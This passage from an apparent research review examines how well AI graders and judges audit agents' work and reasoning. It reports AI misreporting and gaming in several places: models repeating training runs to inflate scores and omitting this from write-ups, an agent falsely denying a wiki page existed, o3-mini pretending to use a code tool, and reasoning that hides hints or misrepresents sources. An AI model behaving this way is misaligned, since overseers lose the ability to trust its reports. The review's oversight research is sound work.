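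In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran the test on current judges in October 2026. The test has 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten the clearer answer so that its reasoning made no sense but its conclusion stayed the same. A judge that preferred the clearer answer before the rewrite should now prefer the other one. The researchers counted how often each judge failed to switch and corrected the figure for verdicts that change by chance.

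GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, missed 35 of every 100 flaws, while GPT-4o missed one. Five models from 2026 missed between two and ten, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at two, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at five, GPT-6.1 Sol at seven and Gemini 3.8 Flash at ten. Eight cheaper judges that return a probability instead of text missed between one and twelve.

These low rates are only somewhat reassuring, because the flaws are absurd. One question asks for the price of a pen that costs $1 less than a magazine, where the magazine costs half as much as a $4 book. The rewritten solution brings in the riddle of the Sphinx, unicorn horns and a dragon's scale before it arrives at $1. A judge can spot this without checking any inferences. The test also can't show that the right answer caused a judge to miss a flaw, because both answers in every pair are right. To show that, researchers would have to attach the same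 bad reasoning to right and wrong answers.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, come closer to this comparison. They had ten models write answers with deliberately flawed explanations, then asked each model whether its own work fitted that description. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.58 when the answer was right and 0.79 when it was wrong. The difference may arise because bad reasoning is harder to notice when the answer is right. It could also arise because a wrong answer gives the model a second fault to notice, or because some of the explanations weren't flawed at all. Scores for right answers also varied widely between models, from −0.05 for GPT-5 to 1.00 for GPT-4o.

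AI judges can miss subtle gaps in reasoning. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a model drew a conclusion from two facts but left out the rule that connected them. A formal proof checker rejected the step, but the AI judges accepted it, apparently because they supplied the missing rule themselves.

Knowing the right answer might still help a judge that can't solve the problem. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) questions whether a model that can't tell if an answer is correct can reliably assess the reasoning behind it. The right answer would show such a judge which of two plausible derivations had gone wrong, as Hedden describes. It would not help in the pen example, because the sound and absurd derivations both end at $1.

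### Telling an AI grader the result

A limited search in December 2026 found no study that gives AI graders complete information about a decision and varies only its outcome, as Baron and Hershey did with people. The closest, *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), had agents write software tests for known bugs and collected 1,255 records of their work. Only 208 runs produced a good test, which had to fail because of the bug, pass once developers had fixed it, and keep failing after an unrelated change to the code.

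An AI judge, Qwen3-32B, rated the quality of the work in each record. In one condition it was given only the record, and in another it was also given the result the researchers got when they ran the finished test on the faulty code. Yan and colleagues measured how often the judge rated a run that produced a good test above one that did not, where 50% is chance. It did so 72.8% of the time without the result and 83.1% with it. Showing the judge the developers' actual fix made no clear difference.

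The result therefore changed what was supposed to be a rating of the work, though this is not necessarily a bias. A test that did not run, or did not fail on the faulty code, could not be a good one, so the judge could use the result to rule out 533 of the 1,255 runs. The agents also had a tool for running their tests on that code, so a decision audit could fairly count it against an agent if it handed in a test that did not run. Yan and colleagues had no separate label for whether each agent had worked sensibly, so they can't say whether the better-informed ratings were fairer to the agents or only closer to the results.

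The blind ratings added information beyond the result. Among the 722 tests that ran and failed on the faulty code, 42.0% of those with above-median ratings were good, compared with 17.2% of the rest. Simple counts, such as how many files the agent had read, could provide most of this added information. Four smaller judges added no clear information beyond the result and the cost of the run. The study did not include any of the leading models.

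### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could settle the question by having AI graders judge the same records with and without their outcomes. The decisions would need to involve luck, such as whether to install an untested patch. Experts who had the full record except the outcome would first label each decision as sound or unsound. Since experts can misread evidence too, some cases should come from simulations in which the researchers know the correct probabilities.

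Each grader would judge three versions of a record: one that ends with the decision, one that adds a good outcome and one that adds a bad outcome. The researchers could create both outcomes by planting a fault in one copy of the patch and leaving the record unchanged. A model that starts each session afresh has no memory of the other versions, so it avoids the problem Baron and Hershey had with students repeating their earlier answers. The cases would have to be new or invented, because a grader's training data may include the result that the researchers are trying to hide. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out that models learn from articles written after an event.

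In some of the trials, the prompt would state how likely the patch was to be safe, given the agent's evidence. The outcome would then add no information about the decision, so any difference between the verdicts after good and bad outcomes would be outcome bias. In trials without that figure, some difference would be reasonable, and in the simulated cases the researchers could compare it with the difference that Bayes' rule allows.

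Researchers choose planted faults without regard to the evidence, so these faults can't show whether knowing the outcome makes graders more accurate. A second set of trials would therefore use the real outcomes and remove parts of the log from some records. Each grader would give one verdict before learning the outcome and another afterwards, much as *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) recommends for other context that might sway a judge. If Hedden is right, the later verdicts should match the experts' labels more often, especially where the log is incomplete. If they match no more often, and the first trials show a clear gap, developers should hide the outcome from graders.

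## How the grader's own knowledge affects its verdict

A developer can hide a decision's outcome from an AI grader, but not what the grader learned in training. The grader uses that knowledge in every case, and it needs some of it. Without some idea of how often software patches fail, it can't tell whether an agent was right to test one. But the same knowledge can also make a grader reject evidence it ought to accept. Suppose a company manual wrongly says that a server restarts in ten seconds, and an agent with no reason to doubt the manual schedules a restart on that basis. A grader that knows the true figure may mark the agent down for the manual's error.

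An ignorant grader needs more information, while an opinionated one needs to set aside some of what it knows. Most of the evidence on both problems comes from questions with one right answer, which are easier to score than decisions.

### Grading against an answer the grader thinks is wrong

A grader given a reference answer only has to compare the answer it is grading with the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the grader believes the reference is false. The study used 13 AI judges and four existing question sets: NQ-Open, PopQA, SciQ (science questions) and FreshQA (which includes facts that change over time). Each question had a true reference and a false one, and a sentence stating each answer. The judges marked both sentences against both references. A judge that follows the false reference should pass the false sentence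 and fail the true one.

In a "random swap", the false reference was another answer of the same type from the same question set. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the false reference was Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan. A judge that reasoned before answering wrote that the reference was incorrect, and failed an answer that matched it exactly. Random swaps did the most damage on SciQ.

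| Judge | Accuracy with the true reference | Accuracy with the false reference | Share of answers matching the false reference that the judge passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% |
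| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% |

GPT-4o scored 49.8%, about what guessing would give, because it failed almost every answer. It wrongly failed 86% of the answers that matched the false reference, and rightly failed 85.5% of the true answers that contradicted it. The small Qwen reasoning model was too lenient. It rightly passed most answers that matched the false reference, but wrongly passed 76% of the true answers that contradicted it. In effect, GPT-4o required an answer to agree with both the reference and GPT-4o's own knowledge, while the small Qwen model accepted an answer that agreed with either.

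Rejecting Bing Russell isn't foolish in itself, because a reference that absurd looks like a clerical error, and a person marking exams would probably query it. More plausible false references did less damage. When GPT-5 wrote them, for example giving "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what makes up Iceland, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell only to 77.1%.

But confusion about the task explains only part of the problem. An explicit instruction to rely on the reference alone reduced GPT-4o's loss on random SciQ swaps from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason first increased the loss to 66.2 points, although reasoning reduced the loss from plausible swaps on all four question sets. Lee and colleagues read 50 random-swap cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In every case, the judge had rejected the reference because it conflicted with its own knowledge.

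### Whether belief is the cause

A judge might also fail because it handles any substituted reference badly. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues asked each judge the questions directly, kept those where its answer differed from the original reference, and used that answer as the swapped reference. On NQ-Open, accuracy was then almost the same with the original and swapped references, so the judges could follow a substituted answer when it matched their own.

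This control is harder to interpret than it looks, because on these questions the original reference is the one that contradicts the judge. If judges always followed their own beliefs over the reference, they should have done clearly better with the swapped reference, but they did about equally well with both. Their beliefs may have been weak on questions where they disagreed with the reference. Some of the pairs were also close in meaning, such as "separationism" and "secularism" for the separation of church and state.

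Two other results suggest that the strength of a judge's belief matters. Judges lost more accuracy when the false reference named a famous person, such as Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, than when it named an obscure one. They also lost more on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly. This is somewhat reassuring for developers, because a judge's memory is most likely to be out of date on quickly changing facts.

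Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists as judges become more capable, and call it a fundamental limitation of current AI judges. Their results support this if "more capable" means larger. On random SciQ swaps, the three Qwen-2.5 models lost 42.3, 49.3 and 57.6 points, and the largest lost the most. But on random swaps across the four question sets, GPT-5 lost 0.4 to 2.8 points, while GPT-4o lost 27.1 to 48.7. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 1.9 to 13.8 points, compared with 13.0 to 49.3 for the ordinary version. Training a model to reason therefore seems to help a great deal, though telling GPT-4o to reason did not reliably help. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and the study tested no later model in its family.

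### Texts based on false data

A groundedness check requires the grader to accept the supplied documents, even if it believes they are wrong. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on turning short data records of local facts about the Czech Republic and Slovakia into sentences. In the counterfactual versions, the researchers had replaced names, places and dates with others of the same type. One record put the Battle of White Mountain in 2013. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year, although its instructions said to preserve every value. A groundedness grader should count 1620 as an error because it doesn't match the record.

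AI judges then rated from 1 to 5 how closely each text followed its data. One judge, Kimi K3, rated the texts from counterfactual data 0.049 points lower on average than those from true data. Another, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, put the difference at 0.177 on the same texts. A researcher who used only DeepSeek would have concluded that the writing models clearly tended to resist false data.

Human ratings of some of the texts suggest that even the smaller figure may come from the judge. On 648 texts, Kimi's scores were higher than the human annotators' by 0.35 points when the data were true and by 0.16 when they were counterfactual. The 0.19-point difference is about four times the penalty in Kimi's scores. It can't be used as an exact correction, because the researchers chose these texts to cover a range of scores rather than at random.

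It is less clear that disbelief caused the bias. When Kochelka and colleagues asked the judges to identify the false sentences, the judges often failed. They didn't penalise the sentences they marked as false more than the human annotators did. The effect was much smaller than GPT-4o's loss on SciQ, perhaps because few models have firm beliefs about obscure Czech and Slovak facts.

DeepSeek's scores were within one point of the human ones on 80.9% of the texts used to tune its instructions, so overall agreement with people would not have revealed that it was exaggerating the difference. To check whether a grader favours evidence it believes, a developer should compare its scores with people's separately on true and false material.

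### Questions the grader can't answer

Ignorance causes the opposite problem. *No Free Labels* (2025) tested whether judges can reliably mark questions that they can't answer themselves. The study corrected the wrong reference answers in MT-Bench, a well-known set of test conversations, and created 160 mathematics and reasoning questions about business and finance, with answers written by experts. Without a correct reference, the judges agreed well with experts only on questions they could answer themselves. Giving them the experts' answers largely solved the problem, which fits the gains that weak graders made from privileged information (see "The case for checking the facts").

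The corrections to MT-Bench also show a risk in training graders to follow references faithfully. A judge that followed references as closely as GPT-5 would have graded answers by the original references, including their errors. A developer could have the judge grade against the reference but separately report any reference that seems wrong. The judge's knowledge would then help find bad references without changing the grades.

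Other researchers have found a weaker link between answering and judging than the exam comparison suggests. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models answer questions from 21 tasks and then judge answers from three other models, most of them weaker than the judges. At first, a judge's own knowledge seemed to matter a great deal. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score as a judge of 88.8 on questions it had answered correctly and 32.7 on the rest.

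Most of that gap could arise without any effect of knowledge. F1 also depends on how many of the answers being judged are correct. If a judge approved everything, its F1 would be 89 on a set of questions where 80% of the answers were correct, and 33 on a set where 20% were. Questions that defeat the judge tend to defeat the other models too, and all 11 judges approved too many answers. Lin and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation:

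> *r*(G, J | A) = [*r*(G, J) − *r*(G, A) × *r*(J, A)] / √[(1 − *r*(G, A)²) × (1 − *r*(J, A)²)]

Here G records whether the judge answered the question correctly, J whether its verdict was correct, and A whether the answer it was judging was correct. The formula removes the influence of A. On the three main datasets, the value was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never reached 0.5. A judge that can't solve a problem may still detect a faulty step in another model's solution. This is more likely when the judge is stronger than the model it grades, as most judges in this study were, so the finding may not apply to a weaker judge supervising a stronger model.

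### Using its own answer as the reference

Lin and colleagues then gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. This raised the partial correlation by about 0.35 on average, and it exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. The higher correlation means that the verdict depends more on whether the judge's own answer was right, not that the grading is better. On MMLU-Pro, the method beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for judges that answered more than half of the questions correctly, and Lin and colleagues expect that threshold to vary between datasets.

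It is easy to see why the judge's own accuracy matters. If a question has one correct answer, and the grader approves only responses that match its own, then

> P(correct verdict) = P(grader's answer is right) + P(both answers are wrong but different)

Suppose the grader is right 80% of the time, the model is right 60% of the time, their errors are independent, and they give the same wrong answer in half of the cases where both are wrong. The grader's verdict is then correct in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 84% of cases. If the grader is right only 40% of the time, its verdict is correct in 52% of cases, and it fails 60% of the correct responses. When both give the same wrong answer, the grader approves the error (see "When the grader and the model make the same mistakes").

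A grader needs less knowledge to audit a decision than to certify an answer, because it needs general knowledge of the subject but not the answer to the case. The results on unanswerable questions show that ignorance is dangerous when the grader has to certify an answer, but how much it harms a decision audit depends on whether the grader can still follow the reasoning.

### Finding a bad step

Mittal and Arike (2026) tested this on mathematics in *C²-Faith*. They took 450 solutions in which people had approved every step and replaced one step in each with a plausible but illogical version. Three judges saw the altered step and the steps before it, and had to say whether the altered step followed from the earlier ones. In a second test, they saw the whole solution and had to find the error.

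| Judge | Altered steps flagged | Sound steps flagged | Altered step correctly located in a full solution | Sound solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | between 55.8% and 68.0% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

Even with these high detection rates, many of the judges' flags would be wrong on real solutions, which contain far more sound steps than bad ones. If one step in ten were bad, only about half of o4-mini's flags would be correct, and about a quarter of DeepSeek's. They did worse with full solutions, where even the most reliable judge reported an error in 40% of the sound ones.

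The judges also failed to notice missing steps. After Mittal and Arike removed 70% of the steps from the middle of the solutions, the judges still rated their completeness at about 3 out of 4. The scores they should have given are less certain, because GPT-4.1, one of the three judges, set those scores after seeing the removed steps. But a grader that fills gaps from its own knowledge may give a model credit for an argument the model never made.

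*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) tested judges on reasoning about supplied passages instead of mathematics. A step counted as faithful if the passages supported its claims or if it followed from them by valid deduction. People labelled 2,044 steps from 437 pieces of reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge at finding unfaithful steps, with an F1 of 81.5, followed by GPT-5.4 at 78.5. Llama 3.1 8B scored 45.8. The judges would probably do better on ordinary material, because the researchers selected reasoning on which three other AI judges disagreed.

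About half of the pieces of reasoning with an unfaithful step still reached the right answer, so checking only the answer would have missed them. Even an imperfect judge of steps can be useful. When Pham and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with rewards for correct answers only, its accuracy rose, but the share of its steps that another AI judge rated faithful fell from 67.7% to 63.6%. Adding a reward for faithful steps raised that share to 74.6%, and accuracy rose slightly further. In a larger version of the model, the share did not fall when training rewarded only answers, but the extra reward still helped.

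### Ignorance or a long record?

A judge may miss a bad step because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or because it loses track of the step in a long record. *Time to REFLECT* provides some evidence on this by having judges score the original record of a research agent's work and a copy with one planted flaw. A judge got credit only if it scored the original higher. Ties counted as failures, so guessing would not produce a score of 50%. Qwen3-32B scored 0% on the reasoning tests, probably because it gave both records the same score in most pairs.

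When the judges saw the relevant step instead of the full record, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the reasoning tests rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 24.1% to 55.4%. Neither judge had learned anything new about the subject, so much of their apparent ignorance came from having too much to read at once. But the judges were better at spotting some flaws, such as shallow reflection, when they had the full record.

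Better instructions can help too. In Pham and colleagues' tests, adding a list of common types of error to the prompt, such as treating a possibility as a certainty, raised Gemma 4 31B's score from 68.8 to 77.5 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 68.7 to 74.6. The list contained no facts about the passages. Developers could therefore try showing a grader one step at a time, with a list of likely errors, before looking for a more knowledgeable grader.

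### True reasons that don't help

The choice of question can matter even more. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026), AI models explained why a rule-based system had denied a request. In one case, a family with assets above the limit and a suitable home of its own applied for public housing. Either fact was enough to disqualify it. A model truthfully explained that the family's assets were too high, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be denied again because of the home.

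An explanation can help only if it mentions at least one changeable fact from every independent reason for the denial. In symbols, if Δ is the set of changeable facts it mentions and *R₁*, …, *Rₖ* are the sets of facts behind the separate reasons, then

> some change to the facts mentioned can reverse the denial if and only if Δ ∩ *Rᵢ* ≠ ∅ for every *i*

The housing explanation covers the family's assets but not its home, so it fails. A computer can apply this test exactly, which gave Arunkumar V a reliable label for each explanation. Three AI judges then rated 2,800 explanations from 20 models, all for denials that had more than one reason. Each judge saw the case, the person's request and the explanation. The study used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated helpful explanations from unhelpful ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen helpful explanation gets a higher rating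 than a randomly chosen unhelpful one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Judge | "Are the reasons correct?" | "Would acting on the explanation work?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The low scores in the middle column are largely due to the question the judges were asked. A true reason may not help, so even perfect answers about truth would not identify the helpful explanations. The judges also answered the question poorly, barely distinguishing explanations that gave a real reason from those that didn't (AUROC 0.54 to 0.56).

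The judges had the same information for both questions, so GPT-6 Luna had the information it needed to recognise a useless explanation when it rated the reasons as correct. The result held when it answered the questions separately. Qwen3.8-27B did much worse on the better question, so a developer can't assume every judge will answer it well.

A high rating for helpfulness doesn't guarantee good advice either. An explanation passes the exact test if some change to the facts it mentions would work, even if it doesn't specify which change to make. When Arunkumar V had three small models advise people on what to change, the advice worked as written in 59–64% of the cases that passed the test.

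The choice of question also matters in a decision audit. Suppose an agent installs a patch without testing it and explains, truthfully, that the patch came from a trusted supplier. The grader should ask whether the agent's evidence made installing the patch a better bet than testing it. If the grader asks only whether the explanation is true, the agent passes even if its evidence favored testing.

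### Choosing between research proposals

The housing judges could work from written rules, but the knowledge behind many expert decisions is harder to write into a prompt. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. In August 2026, the best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs has a standard error of about five percentage points, so 60% is only about two standard errors above chance.

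In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), Sarah Wang reports that newer models did no better in November. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. It seems unlikely that models this capable failed because they lacked facts about AI. They may lack a researcher's practical experience of which ideas tend to fail, or they may weigh a proposal's merits differently from the experts. The experts' labels are also imperfect evidence of which proposal was better, since people agreed with them only about three quarters of the time.

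### How much knowledge is enough

A grader needs more accurate knowledge when the decision is close. In the patch example, testing is the best choice across such a wide range of failure rates that a grader could overestimate the 5% rate twelvefold, or underestimate it sevenfold, and still reach the right verdict. If an outage lost only 30 points, testing would become the best choice at a failure rate of about 7.4%, so a grader that estimated 7.5% instead of 5% would reach the wrong verdict.

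To find out how much knowledge real graders need, researchers could build simulated cases in which they know what the evidence supports. Before showing a grader any case, they would ask it for the general facts the case depends on, such as the failure rate. The grader would then judge the decision in three fresh sessions, once with the record alone, once with the correct general facts added, and once with irrelevant facts of the same length added. If the correct facts improved its verdicts mainly where its own estimates had been wrong, lack of knowledge was the problem. If the correct facts made little difference, the grader was probably misreading the record or reasoning badly from it.

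The same cases could measure whether a grader sets its own beliefs aside. Researchers would take a document that the model had no reason to doubt and replace one statement with a false one that supported the same decision just as strongly. The grader's verdict should stay the same. The false statements would need to include some that the grader confidently knows to be false as well as obscure ones, since Lee and colleagues found that the strength of a judge's belief affects how far it resists contrary evidence.

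Researchers could vary the cost of an outage so that some decisions are close and others are easy. They could then plot how often the grader is right against the error in its estimates, and see how large that error can get for each kind of decision before the grader's verdicts become unreliable. They should also include graders weaker than the models they judge, because developers will have to rely on such graders if models become better than any available supervisor.

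## Whether the record shows what the model saw and did

A grader with all the general knowledge of patches it needs can still reach the wrong verdict if the record of the case is faulty. Unless the grader collects its own evidence, its verdict will reflect every fault in the record. In the patch example, the agent may never look for an important piece of evidence, may misreport what it finds, or may receive evidence that is false or out of date.

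| Fault | Example | What a careful reader of the record can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence the agent never looked for | The supplier's list of known problems warned about the patch, but the agent never opened it | The log shows no visit to the list, but a reader will notice this only if they know the list exists |
| Evidence the agent misreported | The agent wrote that the patch had passed its tests, but the tests had run on an older version | Detectable if the record includes the test output, but not if it includes only the agent's account |
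| Evidence that was false or out of date when it arrived | A status page said that a backup server was working, but nobody had updated the page for a week | Detectable if the page carries a date or another source disagrees, but otherwise not |

A misreported test can reverse a grader's verdict. If the test catches nine faults in ten, a grader relying on a false report that the patch passed will value installing it at about 8.4 points, more than the 7.9 points for testing it again. Since the test never ran on this version, installing the patch was worth −5.5 points.

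An out-of-date status page does less harm to the audit. If a working backup would reduce the loss from an outage to 30 points, an agent with no reason to doubt the page was right to install the patch untested. A grader that also relies on the page will be right to approve the decision, but its approval doesn't show that the service is safe. The grader makes a mistake only if it overlooks a reason to doubt the page, such as an old date.

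### When a larger sample can't help

Missing evidence is the hardest fault to notice, even for people whose job is to look for it. Mauldin and Wolfe (2013), in *How Do Auditors Address Control Deficiencies that Bias Accounting Estimates?*, gave a case study to 81 senior auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. The auditors had three and a half years of experience on average. The company in the case builds production systems under contracts that take a year or more, and it records revenue as the work progresses:

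> share complete = cost so far / (cost so far + estimated cost to finish)

If the estimate leaves out future costs, the contract looks closer to completion than it is. Suppose a $12 million contract has cost $6 million so far and will cost another $4 million. It is 60% complete, so the company should have recorded $7.2 million in revenue. If the estimate omits $1 million of the remaining cost, the contract looks 67% complete and the company records $8 million.

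In the case, the engineer responsible for these estimates had left abruptly, and an inexperienced replacement was skipping a required step. Some participants read that the step was checking subcontractors' documents, and others that it was comparing the estimates with those of project supervisors. All the participants read that the estimates were consistently too low and that revenue was therefore overstated. The original audit plan was to examine a sample of the engineering department's cost reports, and the auditors had to say whether a larger sample would be enough to deal with the problem.

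It would not, because the reports contain only the costs that the engineers included. An auditor who checks a report against the process that produced it will find that they agree, however many reports the auditor checks. The general point is that when someone averages *n* independent measurements from the same source,

> average squared error = bias² + variance / *n*

A larger sample reduces the second term but does not change the bias. Fifty-three auditors recognized that a larger sample would not be enough, and 26 thought it would.

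Mauldin and Wolfe had also shown some of the auditors favourable results from the planned tests. This made no clear difference at first: 12 of the 44 who saw the results thought a larger sample would be enough, compared with 14 of the 35 who did not. All the participants then read a two-page tutorial, which explained that noisy evidence requires a larger sample and biased evidence requires a new source. Eight of the 14 mistaken auditors who had not seen the favourable results then changed their minds, but none of the 12 who had seen them did. The groups are small, but the difference suggests that favourable results from a faulty process can make a mistaken belief harder to correct.

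Knowing that something was missing did not always help the auditors find it. When the missing input was the supervisors' judgment, 24 of the 38 auditors chose to check the subcontractors' documents, which would not contain it. The other 14 chose the better test, asking the customer to confirm the whole estimate.

Running an AI grader five times on the same log reduces random variation between verdicts, but the log won't contain a warning from a page the agent never opened. To find that warning, the developer needs a source outside the agent's run. *AS 2501* similarly requires auditors to test whether a company's data are complete.

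### A page the agent never opened

*GroundEval* includes such a case, set in a simulated company. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to find out whether anyone had created a page involving an employee called Jamie on the company's internal wiki, Confluence, on 2 March 2026. The page existed, but the agent said it did not, cited a meeting and a different page in support, and never opened the page that would have proved it wrong. Two AI judges scored the answer highly, with Kimi-K2.6 giving it 0.90 and ChatGPT-5.5 giving it 0.85. Kimi credited the agent with checking "all Confluence activity on that date".

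The judges had only the question and the agent's prose, so they could not tell which pages it had opened. The case illustrates the danger of grading from an agent's own account. It is a single example, and it does not show that AI judges would miss the gap if they had the log.

*GroundEval* uses a program instead of an AI judge. For each question about whether something is absent, the program compares the log with a list of places an agent should check. The agent scored 0 for its answer and 0.273 for its search. The search counts for 70% of the score on these questions, so the combined score was 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191.

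The list of places came from the simulation's settings, which real companies do not have. For other uses, *GroundEval* drafts the requirements by observing an agent at work, and a person then corrects the draft. The draft omits any system the observed agent never used, so the final requirements will have the same gap unless the reviewer notices it.

AI judges can find steps that an agent skipped when they have the full log and a good list of what to check. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, wrote 133 yes-or-no checks for 20 research tasks, such as whether the agent had looked up a race calendar. GPT-4.1 then applied the checks to the full record, including every tool call. Its answers matched human annotations 94–99% of the time. In one run, o3-mini pretended to use a code tool to add up the points in a Formula 1 race, and it failed the check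 that required the tool. The study is small, and the people who wrote the checks already knew a good route to each answer, which a developer auditing an unfamiliar decision may not know.

### Write-ups that leave out failed attempts

Misreporting does not always involve a false statement. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, describe a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a new method for training AI models. Sol's method achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human method that neither model had seen, and Fable's method did not improve performance.

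Their write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to make a useless method look good. If such a method's score has a standard deviation of one point between runs, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above its true level. The transcripts showed that both models knew the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measures. Sol's write-up left them out. Both write-ups barely acknowledged the earlier work their methods drew on.

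Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. An auditor can leave that open, because the log shows how many training runs there were. The write-up does not, so even a perfect reader could not work out the number from it alone. That limit also applies to AI checkers, although they have become very good at spotting errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the best one found 99% of the errors in a set of single-error tests on policy research, up from about 30% for the best models eighteen months earlier.

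### How often written reasoning states what drove an answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a grader may treat this text as a record of why the model chose as it did. To test whether it is one, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they assume the hint influenced it and check whether the reasoning acknowledged this:

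> acknowledgment rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions and found an average acknowledgement rate of 69.7% across 10,276 influenced answers, with models ranging from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The rate also depended on the type of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% of hints presented as the model's own earlier answer.

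The higher average does not show that models have become more open. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure for a model of the same name. But Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the two studies may have counted acknowledgments differently. Classifying the models' answers a second way raised Young's overall average from 69.7% to 82.6%.

Final answers omit some of the information in the reasoning. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A developer who stores only the final answers therefore loses most of these references.

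Agents get much of their evidence through tools, where written reasoning seems less reliable. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open-weight models for views on matters such as a county's vote on resettling refugees. Each model was also given text that indicated the user's own views, worded identically whether it appeared in the user's message or in a tool's output. When an answer followed the user's views, the model's reasoning was less likely to state a decision to do so if the text had come through a tool. This was true of all 15 models, with differences of 8 to 77 percentage points. The study measured flattery, not the weighing of evidence, but a maintenance agent also learns about a patch mainly through tools.

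Written reasoning can also mislead graders. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), models sometimes make an error in one step and correct it later without mentioning it, so a grader may blame a model for a mistake that had no effect. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models' reasoning about sources that conflicted with their views. In about 65% of cases, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then misrepresented it. GPT-4o most often failed by distorting the source while its reasoning discussed only the document's structure. A grader who has the original source can detect both kinds of distortion by comparing the source with the output. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that graders' verdicts can also shift when only the agent's written reasoning changes.

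There is still a case for keeping the model's reasoning in the record. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may need to write out its reasoning to plan a complicated repair. Owen and Bye also learned from the models' own words that the models knew the repeated runs would inflate their scores. Such an admission is useful evidence, but a reviewer who finds none has only weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

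### Logs that the model does not write

The most direct remedy for misreporting is to have the software that runs the agent record every tool call and its output in a log the agent can't change. A grader can then compare each of the agent's statements with what the tool returned. TRACE applies the same principle by excluding an agent's thoughts from its evidence bank. If the software shortens a long test report before passing it on, the log should contain both the original and the shortened version. Otherwise the grader may blame the agent for ignoring a failure that the shortened version left out.

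A log records only what passes through the monitored tools. It omits evidence that a developer inserted into the prompt in advance, an example *GroundEval* gives, and anything the model remembers from training. A reader also can't tell from a log whether the model noticed a warning in the middle of a long output, although a decision audit can usually hold the model responsible for evidence it received.

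To help identify outdated sources, the record needs to show when someone last updated a source and when the agent read it. *GroundEval* uses such dates to catch agents that rely on hindsight. One of its sample questions asks whether an employee could have known by 5 March that a customer was likely to leave, and an agent fails if it relies on a report from 12 March. But dates don't show whether a source is accurate, since a supplier can publish false release notes on the same day the agent reads them.

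A developer can also require the agent to cite a numbered log entry for every factual claim. A program can check that the entry exists, and a grader can check that it supports the claim. This would expose an agent that claimed a test had passed when the test never ran. It would not have exposed the repeated training runs, because a model can cite its best run accurately and leave out the others, so for experiments the developer should have a program list every run from the log, including the failures.

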